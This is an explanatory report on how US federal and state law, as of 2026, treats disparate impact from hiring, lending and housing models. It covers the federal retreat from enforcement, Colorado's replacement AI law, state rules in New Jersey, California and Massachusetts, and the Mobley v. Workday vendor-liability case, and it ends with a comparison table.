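In July the EEOC (2026) separately proposed to end the workforce reports known as EEO-1 to EEO-6 and related recordkeeping, which would reduce what outsiders can see of an employer's workforce. Seyfarth calls the reporting the federal government's most comprehensive source of demographic information about US workforces. The reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they don't show how a hiring model scored anyone. But they can show that an employer has unusually few workers from some group, which is a reason to examine its model.

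### What federal agencies stopped enforcing

The withdrawal began before the Justice Department's opinion. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability and the attorney general to start repealing the regulations that created it under Title VI. A president can direct agencies this way but cannot repeal a statute, so the order's effect on a given law depends on whether anyone other than an agency can enforce it.

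Title VI covers organisations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people cannot sue to enforce the disparate impact regulations issued under it. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact regulations, including a ban on "criteria or methods of administration" that have a discriminatory effect (Federal Register, 2025). The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) made a similar change on June 11, citing the executive order, constitutional concerns and compliance costs.

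Suppose a transit authority with federal transport funding uses a model to choose which bus routes to cut, and the cuts fall mostly on Black neighbourhoods. Before June 2026, residents could have complained to the Department of Transportation based on the effect alone. Under Title VI they now need evidence of intentional discrimination, and without it the authority won't have to explain which other sets of cuts it considered.

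Regulators had come close to requiring consumer lenders to search for less discriminatory models. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises large lenders, reported that its examiners had used open-source debiasing tools to build alternatives to lenders' credit scoring models. Some of these alternatives appeared to reduce disparities with comparable accuracy. Examiners told the lenders to test their models and look for alternatives. These instructions applied to the lenders examined and were not a general rule, but other large lenders could expect an examiner to ask the same of them.

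That expectation did not last long. In April 2025 an internal memo limited the bureau's fair lending work to intentional discrimination with identified victims. In November the bureau proposed to state in the credit regulation that the statute does not allow disparate impact claims. The Office of Legal Counsel holds the same view. HUD's proposal to remove its housing rule was still pending in August.

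### What private plaintiffs can still use

None of this changed Title VII, which still has its alternatives step. A rejected applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before she can sue. In September 2025 the agency told its staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. An applicant whose charge is closed gets a notice that allows her to sue, but she loses the EEOC's investigation. The EEOC can demand an employer's records without going to court, whereas she has to start a lawsuit and survive a motion to dismiss before she can see how a model performed.

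Tenants and mortgage applicants can sue for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, because *Inclusive Communities* rests on the statute, not on HUD's rule. Other borrowers are in a weaker position because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows such claims. A lender can now ask a judge to adopt the federal government's reading that it does not, though the judge need not accept it.

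A plaintiff in a private lawsuit could still cite section 3B of the guidelines as evidence of what careful employers do when they validate a test, but a judge will probably give it less weight now that the agencies behind it have disowned it.

The federal credit regulation generally requires a lender to keep an application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months, but an applicant has five years to sue under the credit statute. The owner of Model A could therefore lawfully delete an application file almost three years before the time to sue runs out. The regulation also doesn't generally require the owner to keep the models it tried and rejected, because it didn't use them to evaluate anyone.

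Once a model's owner expects a lawsuit, court rules require it to preserve relevant evidence, including any record it has of searching for a less discriminatory model. A lender that has such records can't delete them when a complaint arrives.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado came closer than the federal government to regulating how developers build models. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact. The law did not mention a search for less discriminatory alternatives, but reasonable care could plausibly include one, at least for a developer that knew of a large disparity and could retrain its model cheaply.

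Colorado repealed its AI Act before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments, and relies mainly on disclosure. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, insurance and public benefits.

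Developers must give deployers technical documentation that describes the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, the categories of training data as far as the developer knows them, known limitations and risks, and how to monitor the tool and review its output. They must also tell deployers about material updates. Deployers must notify people that they use the tool and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years.

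If a lender used Model A in Colorado, a rejected Black applicant could learn that a model had influenced the decision and challenge an error in her credit file. She would not learn how the model's approval rates differ by race, or that Model B exists. Human review might get her the loan, but it wouldn't change the model for later applicants.

The developer's documentation could reveal more, because an 18-point selection-rate gap is arguably a known risk. But the developer must disclose only the risks it knows about. A developer that has never compared results by race has no gap to disclose, which gives developers a reason not to make the comparison. The required records also show only that a company gave the right notices and documentation, which it can do without training a second model.

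The law's liability provisions give developers a small incentive to record their search for less discriminatory models. When someone sues over such a decision under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, the developer and deployer share liability according to their relative fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own conduct to the other. The developer is generally not liable if the deployer used the tool outside its intended or documented purpose. A developer could use a record of its search to argue that little of the fault was its own, and a deployer could cite the lack of a record to argue that the developer was more at fault.

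Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the new law itself gives individuals no right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible.

### New Jersey, California and Massachusetts

Other states have kept disparate impact law and applied it to automated decisions. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025, the same month the Justice Department repealed its own under Title VI. The New Jersey rules interpret the state's Law Against Discrimination, which lets private individuals sue, and they cover automated hiring tools. In an employment case, the employer must justify a practice that has a disparate impact, and the worker may then show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest. The rules therefore make alternatives relevant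 in a lawsuit but do not require employers to look for them beforehand.

California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, require employers and other covered bodies to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They don't require anti-bias testing, but they give employers a stronger reason to do it, because evidence of testing, or the lack of it, is relevant when a worker claims discrimination. A court can consider the quality, scope and recency of the testing, its results and the employer's response. An employer that found a large disparity and did nothing would probably be worse off than one that tried several alternatives and adopted the best. The regulations also treat a company as an employer's agent if it carries out functions such as screening applicants on the employer's behalf, so they can cover vendors.

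California's housing regulations go further. A business whose practice has a discriminatory effect must prove that the practice is necessary and that no feasible alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less discriminatory effect. HUD declined in 2013 to make defendants prove the second point. If Model A were used to decide California mortgage applications, its owner would have to prove that no such alternative existed, even if the plaintiff had not built Model B. The regulations don't say when the owner must search for alternatives, but an owner that had never searched would find this very hard to prove.

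Massachusetts has imposed documentation requirements on a lender through a settlement. In July 2025 its attorney general announced that Earnest, a student loan company, would pay $2.5 million to resolve claims about its lending practices, including its use of AI models. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which she said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A similar concern led to the Upstart monitorship. The settlement requires Earnest to adopt written policies for its models, test them for unfair results and document its compliance.

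The Earnest settlement binds only that company, and no court ruled on the claims. But it shows that a state can treat failure to test as a fault in itself. Dropping the college default rate and measuring the result would also be a small search for a less discriminatory alternative, even if the company called it something else.

### When a vendor can be liable

Most of these rules apply to the company that makes the decision. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a California federal court, tests whether Title VII and similar laws can also apply to the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time.

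In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed. She rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because he alleged that they had given its software their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet or email program, which an employer might use while still making the decisions.

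A developer that sells a model but plays no part in running it has a better argument that it only supplies a tool. A developer whose software automatically rejects applicants is more exposed to liability, and it usually also has the data and engineers to look for less discriminatory alternatives. Judge Lin ruled only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could make Workday liable, and did not decide whether its tools discriminate.

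*Mobley* may clarify less about the duty to consider alternatives than its prominence suggests. In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The Uniform Guidelines don't cover age discrimination, and the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that an employer can defend an age-related disparity by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The employer doesn't have to show that no less harmful method was available. A court could therefore decide the age claims without ruling on whether Workday should have looked for a less discriminatory model.

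The argument that has most weakened federal enforcement also doesn't apply to the age claims. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion because courts don't treat age as a suspect classification, so disparate impact liability for age doesn't raise the same constitutional problem. A vendor could therefore face more federal legal risk over older applicants than over Black applicants, even though only the race claims include the alternatives step.

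### The rules compared

In this table, "search" means looking for a less discriminatory alternative before anyone sues.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Search | Records | Disclosure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines | Deployer | Yes, with reasonable effort, when a validity study is called for | Impact data and alternatives investigated | To agencies that ask | Labor Department copy repealed; EEOC copy proposed for repeal |
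| Title VII | Employer; a vendor that acts as its agent | No | No search record | None about alternatives | Private lawsuits continue |
| Fair Housing Act | Landlord or mortgage lender | No | No search record | None about alternatives | Private lawsuits continue; HUD has proposed removing its rule |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender | No | Applications, generally for 25 months | Reasons for a denial | Disparate impact claims in dispute |
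| Justice and Transportation Title VI rules | Bodies that receive the departments' funds | No | No search record | None about alternatives | Disparate impact provisions repealed |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developer and deployer | Not expressly; reasonable care might have included it | Impact assessments | Yes | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developer and deployer | No | Compliance records for three years | Yes | Due to start on January 1, 2027 |
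| New Jersey disparate impact rules | Mainly the deployer | No | No search record | None about alternatives | Adopted in December 2025 |
| California employment rules | Employer and its agents | No, but testing counts as evidence | System data for four years | None about alternatives | In force since October 2025 |
| California housing rules | Deployer | Not expressly, but it must prove that no feasible alternative exists | No search record | None about alternatives | The deployer bears the burden of proof |
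| Massachusetts settlement | Earnest only | Requires testing | Policies and evidence of compliance | To the attorney general | Agreed in July 2025 |
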